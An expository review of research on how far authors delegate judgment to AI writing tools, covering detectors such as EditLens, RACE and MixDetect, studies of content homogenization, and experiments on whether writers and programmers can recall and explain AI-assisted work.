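### EditLens: scoring the extent of editing

EditLens scores a finished text from 0, for human writing, to 1, for text that is effectively all AI. Most of its creators work at Pangram Labs, which sells detection software. They collected reviews, news, stories and educational web pages from before 2022, then had three models either edit these texts or write new ones to match them. The 303 editing instructions ranged from correcting grammar to adding anecdotes.

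Because Thai and colleagues had both versions of each edited text, they could calculate how far the edit had moved it and train EditLens to predict that distance from the edited version alone. In one version of the method, they measured the distance *d* between the embeddings of the two texts and turned it into a training label:

- 0 if *d* is at most 0.03
- (*d* − 0.03) / (0.15 − 0.03) if *d* is between 0.03 and 0.15
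- 1 if *d* is at least 0.15

An edit that moves a text by 0.09 therefore gets a label of 0.5. In another version, the label depends on how many phrases in the edited text have a close match in the original. The best-performing detectors divide the amount of editing into bands and estimate the probability *p* that a text falls in each band. The text's score is Σ*pm*, the average of the bands' midpoints *m* weighted by those probabilities.

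EditLens used two thresholds to sort texts into human-written, AI-edited and AI-generated with 90.2% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for GPTZero. It was 94.0% accurate at separating human text from text with any AI involvement. Its performance fell moderately on emails and on text from a Llama model, neither of which was in the training data.

An independent test was less favorable on telling AI-edited text from AI-generated text, the distinction that matters more for delegated judgment. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, used two smaller versions of EditLens. The better version scored an AI-edited text higher than a human one 97% of the time. It scored a text that AI had generated from scratch higher than an AI-edited one 85% of the time, and the other version did so only 71% of the time.

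A simple classifier using 14 measures of style correctly distinguished AI-edited from AI-generated text 98% of the time, though training on similar texts gave it an advantage. Shan and colleagues found that text generated from scratch had a more varied vocabulary than human text and higher entropy, meaning its words were spread more evenly. Editing made the vocabulary only slightly more varied and lowered the entropy. AI-edited text therefore doesn't fall between human and AI text on every measure, so a single scale from one to the other loses information about how a model was involved.

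Even a perfect EditLens score would not measure how much judgment an author had delegated. Thai and colleagues ran nine standard requests from the writing assistant Grammarly on human texts. "Fix any mistakes" produced the lowest scores. "Summarize this" and "Make it more detailed" produced the highest, although a faithful summary contains only the author's claims and added detail may contain the model's. The labels can also miss a change in the argument. When Claude reversed a student's premise about self-driving cars, for example, the embedding might have barely changed.

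### RACE: separating the first draft from the final wording

In *Beyond the Final Actor*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2026) try to determine who created a text and who edited it last. Their detector, RACE, estimates the probability that a finished text belongs to each of four classes. The last column of the table gives the share of each class that RACE identified when its threshold allowed 1% of texts from the other classes to be mislabeled as that class.

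| First draft | Final wording | Class | Identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | Human-written | 99.0% |
| Human | AI | LLM-polished | 83.6% |
| AI | AI | LLM-generated | 74.2% |
| AI | Human | Humanized | 75.4% |

RACE uses a text's wording to infer its editor and the way its ideas connect to infer its creator. Software divides the text into units of about a clause, then links them in a tree whose branches have labels such as "cause", "contrast" or "elaboration". For example, in "The office will disappoint people because it can only write letters", the second clause explains the first. Human authors in the data more often attributed statements to someone or placed events in time, while models more often elaborated on a point or gave a cause.

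These habits partly survive editing. Li and colleagues counted the relations in each text and compared the counts on a scale where 1 means identical proportions. Human texts had an average similarity of 0.92 to their polished versions and 0.84 to AI-generated counterparts. AI-generated texts had an average similarity of 0.95 to their humanized versions. The averages are too close, and individual texts vary too much, for these counts alone to identify who drafted a text. RACE therefore feeds both the tree and the wording into a neural network.

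The researchers trained the network to minimize the sum of two losses, L = L_con + L_ce. The cross-entropy loss, L_ce, is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The contrastive loss, L_con, is high when texts from the same class have dissimilar internal representations or texts from different classes have similar ones. L_con helps the network tell polished texts from generated ones, which are easy to confuse because a model worded both. Without L_con, the share of polished texts that RACE identified fell from 84% to 78%, and the share of generated texts from 74% to 69%.

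On this test, RACE is good at distinguishing polishing from drafting. Even if every text it wrongly labeled "polished" had been AI-generated, it would have given that label to polished texts nearly 50 times as often as to generated ones. But it does much worse on unfamiliar genres. When the researchers left one genre out of the training data and tested RACE on it, the average share it identified correctly fell from 83% to 76% for research papers, 60% for student essays, 44% for news and 31% for stories. Speeches like Oliver's would also be an unfamiliar genre. Li and colleagues advise checking the results manually before acting on them.

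The labels come from HART, a collection that Bao, Rong and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Decoupling Content and Expression*. They had models polish or restructure human texts, and write other texts from only a title or prompt. People, software or other models then reworded some of the AI-generated texts. RACE's "humanized" class includes 1,015 texts that people or software had edited, so the final wording was not always human.

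HART leaves out the many texts that a model drafts from a person's notes, such as a company announcement that ChatGPT writes from supplied facts. RACE would have to put such a text in one of its four classes. It defines the "creator" as whoever produced the first full draft, but someone else may have decided what the text would claim.

Bao, Rong and colleagues also built a detector that handles content more directly. They had a model restate each text in plain language, then looked for signs of AI in both the restatement and the original. This raised the score for detecting AI content from 0.711 to 0.855, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The method assumes that rewording leaves content intact. *Triospect* (2026) makes a similar assumption when it represents a humanized text as AI-planned content in a person's wording. Claude's reversal of the student's premise violates this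 assumption.

A more recent detector improves on RACE but has similar limits. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *D2C-Routing*, train separate parts of a network to estimate the origin of the content and of the wording. Their full system correctly identified 86% of texts on average, 6.5 percentage points more than RACE did on the same data. It had the most trouble distinguishing AI content in human wording from text that was entirely AI. It judges content partly by how a text keeps returning to the same people and things and how its points connect, which Chen and colleagues call "proxies for information planning". An author who has AI organize a speech but keeps every claim could therefore appear to have handed over the content.

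### MixDetect: locating the edited words

MixDetect (Bao, Ren and colleagues, *MIXDETECT*, 2026) estimates the probability *q* that AI edited each word, and the intensity *μ* of the edit if there was one, instead of giving one score for the whole text. Like EditLens, it needs only the finished text once trained.

To create the training labels, the researchers aligned each original in the EditLens data with its edited version:

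- A word that the model kept has *q* = 0 and no intensity.
- A word that replaced another has *q* = 1. Its intensity is 1 minus the similarity between the two words in context.
- A word that the model added has *q* = 1 and an intensity of 1.

The training loss penalizes errors in *q* for every word, but errors in *μ* only for words that the model actually edited. If unchanged words counted as having zero intensity, the estimate of *μ* would depend on whether an edit happened as well as how large it was.

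For a whole text, MixDetect calculates the scope *Q* (the average of *q*) and the average intensity *M* of the edits. The overall amount of editing is *S* = *QM*. *S* is 0.12 both when a model changes 60% of the words with an average intensity of 0.2 and when it changes 15% with an average intensity of 0.8. EditLens might give these two texts the same score, but MixDetect would give them different values of *Q* and *M*.

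Given one edited word and one unedited word, MixDetect gives the edited word the higher probability 88.5% of the time. A version also trained on fully AI-generated text reached an F1 score of 0.916 for sorting texts into human, edited and generated, compared with 0.904 for the largest EditLens model. F1 combines missed cases with false alarms, and 1 is perfect. On the texts from Saha and Feizi's test, *S* rose from 0.085 for extremely minor polishing to 0.317 for major polishing. Its correlation with the requested amount of polishing was 0.58, compared with 0.47 for a smaller version of EditLens.

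MixDetect also distinguishes AI editing from human revision. Bao, Ren and colleagues tested it on 86 student essays about self-driving cars, apparently the same ones Abdulhai and colleagues used. The average *S* was 0.011 both before and after the students revised their own drafts, but 0.594 after AI edited them. The student who added a paragraph about hackers would presumably have kept a low score, because the new wording was human. The score would have been just as low if the student had taken the idea from a chatbot and written the paragraph unaided.

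However, MixDetect's estimate for a word also depends on the surrounding text, so it is not a record of who typed that word. When professional writers edited AI-generated passages, the estimates fell by an average of 0.309 in the parts they changed and 0.106 in the parts they left alone.

It can also miss some of the edits that matter most. A deleted word gets no label because it isn't in the finished text, so MixDetect can't show where a model removed "perhaps". A "not" that a model inserts into a 400-word speech can add at most 1/400 to *S*.

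### A reworded argument and a retyped one

Suppose the imaginary legislator reads the bill and writes, "People will think this office can fix their problem. It can't. All it can do is write letters." She asks a model to reword her whole argument, and this passage becomes, "Residents may expect the office to resolve their concerns, yet its authority extends no further than correspondence." She checks that the new version still says what she meant and delivers it.

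Her colleague asks a chatbot for an argument against the office. It answers, "The proposed office would duplicate existing oversight functions and thereby diffuse accountability." He doesn't ask whether any existing body does the same work before putting the argument in his own words: "We already have people who do this job. Add another office and nobody will know who to blame."

Nobody has run these detectors on such a pair of speeches. The table shows what their training and test results suggest they would report.

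| Method | Her argument in the model's words | The chatbot's argument in his words |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no detector | Probably AI-written | Probably human-written |
| EditLens | High score, as heavily edited or AI-generated | Low score if he rewords it thoroughly |
| RACE | LLM-polished, if her structure survives | Humanized if he keeps the chatbot's structure, otherwise perhaps human-written |
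| MixDetect | Edits to most words, and a high *S* | Few edited words if he rewords it thoroughly, and a low *S* |

EditLens and MixDetect would rank her speech as the one with more AI in it. That is correct for the wording, but she made the judgments in her speech and he made none in his. RACE has the best chance of detecting that her speech began with a person and his with a chatbot. Whether it did would depend on how closely he followed the chatbot's structure, and he could hide his speech's origin by putting the point about blame first.

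If he had retyped the chatbot's answer word for word, all four methods would give the same result as for the original answer, because they analyze only the words.

### Who chose the claim

RACE could classify both speeches correctly without showing who chose the claims. She might have got her objection from a chatbot a week earlier, written it down as her own and then asked for the rewording. He might have once worked in an oversight office, told the chatbot about the duplication he saw there and asked it to develop the point. As long as the final wording was the same, RACE would still trace her speech to a human draft and his to an AI draft.

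More training data can't remove this limit, because a method that receives only the text must give identical texts identical results. For EditLens, Thai and colleagues write the best possible prediction as E[Δ(*X*, *y*) | *Y* = *y*], where *y* is the finished text, *X* is the unknown original and Δ is the amount of change between them. This is the average change across all originals that could have led to *y*, weighted by how likely each one is. More data can improve the estimate of that average, but it can't show which original this author started from. An idea that the author read in a chatbot's answer and never copied may not belong to any original text.

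Finding the origin of a claim also doesn't show whether the author weighed it. If the colleague had confirmed that two existing offices do the same work, his speech might have been identical.

To find out who chose a claim, an investigator would need a full process record to see where the claim first appeared. If "duplicate existing oversight functions" first appears in the chatbot's answer, the chatbot probably supplied it. If the prompt already mentions two offices that do the same job, the legislator did. To find out whether he weighed the claim, the investigator would also need evidence such as a search for the existing offices, a follow-up question, a correction, or his answers when asked to defend it.

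Researchers could use such records to test whether detector results show anything about who made the judgments in a text. They could let people write with chatbots as they normally do, then label each claim in the finished texts by who proposed it and whether the author checked it. If RACE's classes predicted those labels well, they could help estimate how often authors in a large collection take their claims from a model. The estimate would hold only for similar writers and models, and it wouldn't establish how any single speech was written. Researchers can't use HART for this test because its labels record who drafted and reworded each text, not who chose or checked its claims.

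## Whether ideas are converging as well as wording

Comparing many speeches might show that their claims have a common source, even though no detector can establish who chose the claims in a single speech. Suppose 50 legislators oppose the advocacy office and, on their own, would raise 20 different objections between them. If they use a chatbot only to polish their speeches, the prose may sound more alike, but all 20 objections should remain. If they ask the chatbot for objections, they may raise only five between them. That drop would be content homogenization, which is what we would expect if the legislators were delegating judgment.

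The test requires researchers to measure ideas separately from wording, and most of the disagreement about the results comes from how they do this.

### Measuring ideas apart from words

The most direct way to measure whether ideas are converging is to have human readers or a language model list the arguments in each text, then count how many different ones the group produced. Rewording an argument doesn't change the count as long as the coders recognize it. But coding is slow, and the result depends on which arguments the coders treat as the same. "It costs too much" and "the money should go to nurses" could be one objection or two.

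For large collections, researchers often measure how widely the texts spread across topics. This measure is much coarser. It can't distinguish between the 50 speeches against the office, because they all have the same topic.

Most studies calculate the average distance between text embeddings, which is convenient but a weak measure of shared ideas. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, had people rate how similar 90 pairs of chatbot answers were in meaning. The correlation between these ratings and embedding similarity was only 0.42, compared with 0.61 when the researchers used the same embedding model to match the answers sentence by sentence. Embedding similarity also rose when two answers had similar grammar.

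Style may also affect scores meant to measure similarity in meaning. In *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025), models wrote texts from summaries of what particular people had written. When the models saw five samples of the person's writing, their texts scored slightly closer to the originals on this kind of measure. The researchers suspect that the closer match in word choice and phrasing helped raise the score.

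A shared subject can have a much larger effect on similarity scores. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that answers to unrelated prompts had a median similarity of about 0.11. Answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief", had a median of 0.70 to 0.72. So a high score may mean only that two people answered the same question.

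Some researchers measure style and meaning with separate embedding models. *emb-diversity* (2026) does this for about 800 human essays and 800 AI essays on the same topics. The average distance between essays in style was 0.348 for the human essays and 0.089 for the AI ones, while the average distance in meaning was almost identical (0.825 and 0.824). The averages for meaning may not show whether ideas converged, though, because a distance of 0.825 is typical of texts on unrelated subjects, so most of the pairs probably came from different topics. If so, AI could have made nearly the same argument in every essay on a topic without changing the average much.

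### Experiments with suggestions

The early experiments compared the work of people who received suggestions from a model with the work of people who didn't. For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023), Padmakumar and He hired 38 experienced writers to produce 300 argumentative essays on ten questions, such as what students most need to learn at school. The writers worked alone, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. Each model offered five continuations when the writer pressed a key, and supplied about a third of the characters in the essays written with it.

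Padmakumar and He had another model summarize each essay as a list of about seven key points. They credited a point to the writing assistant if the assistant had supplied most of the sentence that best matched it. By this measure, the assistant contributed about 40% of the points in the median essay. At one similarity threshold for counting two points as the same, 79% of points were unique when people wrote alone, 78% with GPT-3 and 74% with InstructGPT. Only the drop with InstructGPT was statistically significant. People's own points were no more alike with InstructGPT than with GPT-3, so the convergence came mainly from InstructGPT's suggestions.

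The drop may partly reflect wording, because the researchers measured how similar key points were by their shared words. Writers took about as many points from GPT-3 as from InstructGPT, but the essays written with GPT-3 remained about as varied as unaided ones because its suggestions differed more. A lack of convergence therefore doesn't show that writers came up with their own arguments.

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) studied stories for which a model could supply the idea but a person wrote the text. They asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some had no help, some could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and others could request up to five. Readers rated stories from the five-idea group 8% higher for novelty than unaided stories, but access to ideas also made the stories more alike.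 On a scale from 0 to 100, a story's similarity to the average of the others in its group rose by 0.9 points with one idea and 0.7 with up to five. The effect is modest, although scores in the unaided group spanned only 8.1 points. Stories by people with access to ideas were also about four points more similar to GPT-4's ideas. Shared editing can't explain the convergence, because GPT-4 never edited the stories, though some writers may have reused its phrases.

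In a third experiment, human coding and embedding distance gave different results. Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024), in *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*, analyzed 1,271 ideas from 33 people for tasks such as making a stuffed toy more fun to play with. Each person worked partly with ChatGPT and partly with Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with cryptic advice such as "Turn it upside down". By embedding distance, different people's ideas were closer together with ChatGPT. But when coders sorted the ideas into categories without knowing which tool people had used, the number of unique ideas did not differ significantly. People averaged 0.74 unique ideas with ChatGPT and 0.97 with the cards, and the sample was too small to rule out a real difference of that size.

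On average, participants credited themselves with 48% of the responsibility for their ideas when they used ChatGPT, and 64% when they used the cards. One said that ChatGPT "allowed me to turn my brain off". But about two-thirds had listed ideas of their own before consulting it, and only one participant copied an entire answer without selecting or editing anything.

Most later studies find some convergence. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 19 studies and found a small but statistically significant effect, which was stronger for defined problems than for tasks where almost any answer would do. Dolan (2026) writes in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that many of these studies relied on automated text analysis, so the combined result may partly reflect shared style. Dolan also reports preliminary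 evidence that people's ideas remain more alike after they stop using AI. If this holds up, a model's edits could not easily explain it.

### Separating the plan from the prose

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, separated planning from writing. Each story went through six stages: a plan, a draft and two rounds of review and revision. Some stories were produced entirely by people, some entirely by GPT-4 Turbo, and the rest by people in one role and GPT-4 Turbo in the others. They measured diversity as the average embedding distance between stories that answered the same prompt.

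All-human chains averaged 0.53 and all-AI chains 0.19. The table gives the diversity of the final stories in the mixed chains.

| What people did | Diversity of final stories |
|---|---|
| Wrote the plan | 0.36 |
| Wrote the first draft from an AI plan | 0.28 |
| Commented on the drafts | 0.21 |
| Revised the drafts | 0.40 |

When people supplied only the plan and GPT-4 Turbo wrote every sentence, the variety of the stories was roughly halfway between that of the all-AI and all-human chains, because people had chosen what would happen in them. When people only commented on drafts, the stories were about as similar to one another as those from the all-AI chains. Some of the commenters may have thought carefully about the drafts, but their judgment had little effect on how varied the stories were.

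The all-AI stories were similar in plot as well as prose. In two chains, GPT-4 Turbo independently wrote about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for losing his daughter.

The experiment also showed that rewording can distort diversity scores based on embeddings, either hiding convergence or creating the appearance of it. Over successive revisions, the all-AI stories scored as slightly more diverse, although GPT-4 Turbo was mostly rephrasing the same plots. The stories that began with human plans scored as less diverse, even though they kept most of what people had planned.

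Another way to isolate the effect of editing is to have a model rewrite finished human texts. According to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), Sourati and colleagues studied 880,000 texts and found that the core content stayed the same while the writing became more uniform and less complex. We would expect this if AI were only editing, but the student essays that models rewrote in Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment show that content doesn't always survive.

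Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, had GPT-3.5 improve 3,000 passages from language technology papers that predated ChatGPT, using prompts that colleagues and students said they used. They then compared 20,259 papers published from 2020 to 2022 with 17,501 from mid-2023 to the end of 2024. The published papers changed in some of the same ways as the rewritten passages, with longer words and a less varied vocabulary. Their topics remained broadly comparable across the two periods.

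The stable topics are weak evidence that ideas stayed varied, because Miletić and Falk chose the papers they analyzed partly to limit changes in topic. A topic analysis also wouldn't show whether two papers on the same topic reached the same conclusion or opposite ones.

Controlling for style can also reveal more convergence. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) compares six models' feedback on essays with feedback from people. The models' comments had embedding similarities 27% to 50% higher than those of the human comments. After the researchers masked superficial variation, the gap grew to between 48% and 59%. The models' comments varied more on the surface than in substance. Teachers who pasted in this feedback would give their students much the same advice in different words.

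### Different models, similar answers

Convergence would be limited if writers used different models and those models produced different ideas. Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested this by asking 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. They reported that the answers formed two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". They also found that, for a range of open-ended questions, the 50 most similar answers to each question came from about eight models on average.

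Schaeffer and colleagues dispute how much this shows. The 50 most similar answers came from eight models. They would all have come from one model if the models' answers were completely distinct, and from about 22 if the models were interchangeable, so the result is closer to complete separation. Jiang and colleagues also counted answers as convergent if their similarity exceeded 0.8, a threshold that 61% of same-question pairs passed in one of their tests. But 20% to 32% of the pairs that Schaeffer and colleagues had identified as expressing different ideas also passed it. Some convergence remains after correcting for this, but less than the original comparison implied.

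Sorting the metaphors by what they compare time to gives a clearer result. Of 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models, 90% compared time to a river and 3% to weaving. Of the answers from 15 newer models, 81% used a river. One idea clearly dominates the models' answers, but people have also compared time to a river since antiquity. Jiang and colleagues didn't ask any people for metaphors. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that language models wrote most of the submissions.

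Studies of other tasks do include people. Dolan describes an experiment in which Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave verbal creativity tests to 22 chatbots and 102 people. The chatbots' answers were more alike than the people's. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) finds less variety in AI-generated ideas than in human ones in all five datasets it examines. These comparisons measure similarity between whole responses, but *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) cites an analysis of the ideas in 2,200 college admissions essays. Each additional human essay added more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay.

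Qiu and colleagues compared meaning and wording across 18 models and 279 open-ended prompts. They scored each measure as

*N* = (*D*<sub>random</sub> − *D*<sub>between</sub>) / (*D*<sub>random</sub> − *D*<sub>within</sub>),

where the three terms are the average distances between randomly paired answers, between different models' answers to the same prompt, and between one model's answers to the same prompt. *N* is 1 if two models differ no more than one model differs from itself, and 0 if they differ as much as random pairs. It was 0.91 for embeddings and 0.81 for sentence matching, but only 0.34 for shared word sequences. Part of this contrast arises because random pairs usually answer different questions, which makes any two answers to the same question look close in meaning. Still, Qiu and colleagues conclude that models "say similar things in different words".

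If that is right, ideas can converge while wording stays varied, the opposite of what the editing reading predicts. Fifty legislators who took their objections from several different chatbots might sound different and still raise the same five points. A researcher who looked only for shared vocabulary would miss the overlap in their objections.

### A narrower range of scientific topics

In the largest field study, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), Hao, Xu and colleagues used a classifier to find 310,957 papers that used AI among 41.3 million natural science papers. They drew equal-sized samples of AI and non-AI papers and measured how much of an embedding space each covered. The AI papers covered 4.63% less of the space, and the difference appeared in more than 70% of the 200-plus subfields.

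This is evidence about AI as a research method. Most of the papers used techniques such as support vector machines and neural networks, and many appeared long before ChatGPT. A biologist who trains a network to classify cells may write every word of her paper herself, while a chemist who had ChatGPT write her whole discussion section could count as a non-AI scientist. Hao and colleagues report preliminary signs of the same narrowing since 2023, but these also concern research that uses AI, regardless of who or what wrote the papers.

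The 4.63% figure also compares two groups of papers, so it doesn't mean that science as a whole has shrunk by that much. AI papers make up only 0.75% of the total. Some of the difference might come from shared vocabulary, since papers that all describe neural networks could seem more alike because they use the same terms.

Hao and colleagues found that the availability of data had much to do with where scientists adopted AI. They also checked two alternative explanations, fashion and funding, and found that a topic's prominence and funding priority had little to do with it. AI methods need data, so scientists who use them gather around problems that have plenty of it. They also have a career incentive to do so, since they publish about three times as many papers as other scientists and receive nearly five times as many citations. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish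 cause and effect, and more productive scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools.

This kind of narrowing can happen without anyone delegating judgment. Each scientist may have weighed the options and sensibly chosen the question she could answer. Kulveit and colleagues might still see a problem, because incentives around AI would be steering scientists collectively in a direction nobody chose. But the narrowing can't support the claim that authors let language models decide what their texts say.

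### Shared ideas without delegation, and delegation without shared ideas

Convergence can be a poor sign of delegation even when chatbots cause it. Suppose ten legislators each ask a chatbot for the best objection to the advocacy office, and all ten are told that it would duplicate existing bodies. If each legislator then reads the bill, finds two offices that already do the same work and decides that the objection is sound, all ten speeches will make the same objection even though nobody has delegated any judgment. The same would happen without a chatbot if they had all read the same auditor's report.

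The opposite error is also easy to make. Suppose that two legislators who write without help make the same main argument 10% of the time, and two who take their argument from a chatbot do so 60% of the time. Suppose also that a legislator of one kind matches one of the other kind 10% of the time. If a share *d* of all legislators take their argument from the chatbot, the chance that two randomly chosen legislators agree is

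0.6*d*² + 0.1(1 − *d*²) = 0.1 + 0.5*d*².

Agreement rises only from 10% to 12% when a fifth of authors rely on the chatbot, but it reaches 22.5% when half do. There could therefore be a lot of borrowed argument even if the effect in published text is small, because borrowing makes two authors more likely to agree only if both do it. If the chatbot's arguments varied as much as people's do, as GPT-3's roughly did, agreement would stay at 10% even if everyone used it.

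Different prompts can also make delegated texts look varied. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, one embedding measure of diversity more than tripled, but the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could be due to chance. *IDEAFix* (2026) likewise finds that changing the instructions makes individual ideas more novel but leaves different models' ideas close together. Prompts that include an author's own circumstances may vary the ideas more. A former nurse and a former accountant who each describe their careers to a chatbot could get quite different objections to the office, and each could read them out without thinking about them.

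The timing of convergence would be better evidence than its size. If legislators' favorite objection changed within weeks of a chatbot's update, while the bill and the public evidence stayed the same, it would be hard to find a common source other than the chatbot. Some legislators might still have compared the two objections and preferred the new one. To find out, someone would have to ask them which existing offices do the same work.

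## Whether authors can recall, explain and defend their text

Questioning authors is a more direct way to look for delegated judgment than comparing their texts. For example, a legislator who objects that two offices already do the advocacy office's work can name them if he found them himself, but may have nothing to add if he took the objection from a chatbot. Such questioning is easy to do badly, though. Many studies have mainly tested memory, but forgetting is weak evidence of delegated judgment because people also forget much of what they wrote without AI.

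### Four abilities that studies often mix

Researchers use words such as "recall" and "understanding" for several different abilities. The table illustrates four of them with questions for a legislator who has called the office a duplicate.

| Ability | Question | Who could answer without having weighed the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Quoting | What was your sentence about duplication? | Anyone who memorized the speech |
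| Summarizing | What were your main objections? | Anyone who read the speech attentively |
| Justifying | Which offices do this work, and how well? | Someone who already knows the subject |
| Revising | Both offices close next year. Do you still object? | Someone who reasons quickly |

Being able to quote the text is the weakest evidence of judgment. The chemist in Osaka might be unable to repeat a sentence of her paper's English version, yet able to defend every claim in it. Summarizing shows only that an author knows what the text says, as any careful reader would. Justifying and revising are better tests, especially when the answer isn't in the text. An author who has weighed her position should also be able to say what would change her mind.

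### Essay writers who could not quote themselves

The best-known study of this kind, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), is mainly about quoting. In it, 54 people wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools. Each person used the same method in three sessions while electrodes recorded their brain activity. Afterwards, the ChatGPT users struggled to quote accurately from essays they had written minutes earlier, and they reported the least ownership of their essays.

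The brain recordings showed the weakest connectivity in the ChatGPT group, but they don't show whether anyone weighed an argument. In Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, Kosmyna says more connectivity isn't necessarily good or bad. It may mean deeper engagement, inefficient thinking or overload.

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* that a study of this design would need about 159 participants. They assumed a medium-sized effect and a 95% chance of detecting it, which is stricter than the usual 80%, but 18 people per group is still few. Only 18 people returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote unaided and those who had written unaided used ChatGPT. Stanković and colleagues point out that the study's results and discussion sections contradict each other about which of these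 groups quoted more accurately.

The critics also doubt that reciting a sentence shows much about learning. Kosmyna and colleagues asked participants about their arguments, which would have been a better test, but according to the critics never reported the answers.

The search engine users quoted about as well as the people without tools, so outside help doesn't always weaken memory for a text. But they presumably wrote their own sentences, and people may remember wording better when they write it themselves. If so, someone who thought of every argument and had ChatGPT write the prose would also quote badly. On the project's website, also called *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, the team acknowledges that it didn't separate coming up with ideas from writing them down, so the result can't show which of the two the ChatGPT users had handed over.

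### Programmers questioned about their own code

Experiments with programmers have tested more than whether people can quote their work. Researchers can ask what a line of code does and check the answer, although a program isn't an argument. Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, gave 55 students three problems to solve with either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search. The students then answered ten questions without seeing their code, and answered them again two days later.

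| Measure | With ChatGPT | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the code | 89% | 69% |
| Score on the questions, same day | 41% | 53% |
| Score on the questions, two days later | 39% | 52% |
| Students who accurately recalled a line of their code, same day | 48% | 85% |
| Students who accurately recalled a line of their code, two days later | 45% | 65% |
| Share of the code that students considered their own | 45% | 81% |

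The ChatGPT users' 41% is not strong evidence that they hadn't thought about their work, because students who had just written their programs without AI scored only 53%. The gap in overall scores hardly changed over two days, so the ChatGPT users seem to have taken in less at the start rather than forgotten faster. They also spent about 16 minutes on the problems, compared with 24 for the other group, which may explain part of the gap.

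In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 students build a game similar to tic-tac-toe. Some used an AI agent that edited their code, while others used a chatbot that offered only short, generic examples. The agent users were much worse at recognizing what their code contained and at explaining what its parts were for, but they weren't clearly worse at predicting how the game would behave if a line changed. Those who pasted in instructions or accepted edits automatically tended to understand their code less.

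Both groups then had to extend their games without the agent. The group that had used the agent did slightly better, apparently because they started with better code. Similarly, an author could revise a text well because the model's draft was clear, even if she had contributed little to it.

Neither experiment shows how well a stranger would have answered the same questions. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) includes a comparison with unfamiliar code. Its 35 participants, who were students, academic staff and professional developers, each wrote one short program alone and another with a language model. They then searched for errors that the researchers had planted in both programs and in a third, unfamiliar program. They found 88.5% of the errors in the program they had written alone, 80% in the one they had produced with the model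 and 66.9% in the unfamiliar one.

Participants therefore scored 8.5 percentage points lower when they had worked with the model than when they had worked without it, and 21.6 points lower when they had not worked on the program at all. The first drop is 39% of the second. If we instead use the time they needed to find each error, after Oertel and colleagues' statistical adjustments, the figure is 17%. Neither percentage is precise, because the programs were small and the unfamiliar one contained an extra error. Still, people who wrote with a model understood the result considerably better than people who had not worked on it.

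Authors may not notice the difference. Of 33 participants, 18 rated their understanding of both programs the same. One described checking the AI-generated code as "tests pass, zap, done."

A model can also help people learn. *ChatGPT in Introductory Programming* (2025) reports no significant difference in students' overall scores on concept questions after one assignment. After another, ChatGPT users scored higher, by a margin that barely reached statistical significance. The questions tested general concepts, which a student can learn from a chatbot without examining the program it produced.

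### Oral examinations

At New York University, many students submitted thoughtful project analyses but couldn't explain a single decision in them when their teachers questioned them in class. This led Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026) to build an AI system that conducts oral exams, which they describe in *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*. They think the gap between the students' written work and their spoken answers was too consistent to be explained by nerves. But they call their work a field report, and they don't compare these students with others who had written without AI.

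Students struggled to explain their own work even before ChatGPT. Lehtinen, Lukkarinen and Haaranen (2021), in *Students Struggle to Explain Their Own Program Code*, questioned students in an introductory course about small programs they had just submitted. A third had difficulty answering, though some may have copied their programs. If a third of students who write their own code fail such questioning, and two-thirds of those who let AI write it fail, failing only doubles the odds that AI wrote the code.

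*Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026), the largest of these examinations, tested 247 students on programs they had been allowed to write with AI. An AI examiner asked each student three questions about specific lines. Students could see the code and had up to 16 minutes to type their answers. On the exercise the researchers analyzed most closely, scores on these questions had almost no correlation with the quality of the code (−0.07) but a moderate correlation with students' average grades (0.42).

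Good code was therefore no sign that a student could explain it. But the correlation with grades also suggests a weakness in the test. It measures what students understand when questioned, which isn't always what they understood when they submitted the work. A strong student may be able to explain code she accepted without thinking an hour earlier, and a weak student may be unable to explain code he struggled over for days.

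A single examination is also a poor basis for judging one person. When students took two, typically three weeks apart and on different programs, their scores correlated at only 0.31. Sarne and colleagues cite a similar figure, 0.34, for pairs of short examinations by human staff in another course. The AI grader gave nearly the same score each time it reread a transcript, so inconsistent grading wasn't the main reason for the low correlation. Averages across many people can still reveal differences between groups.

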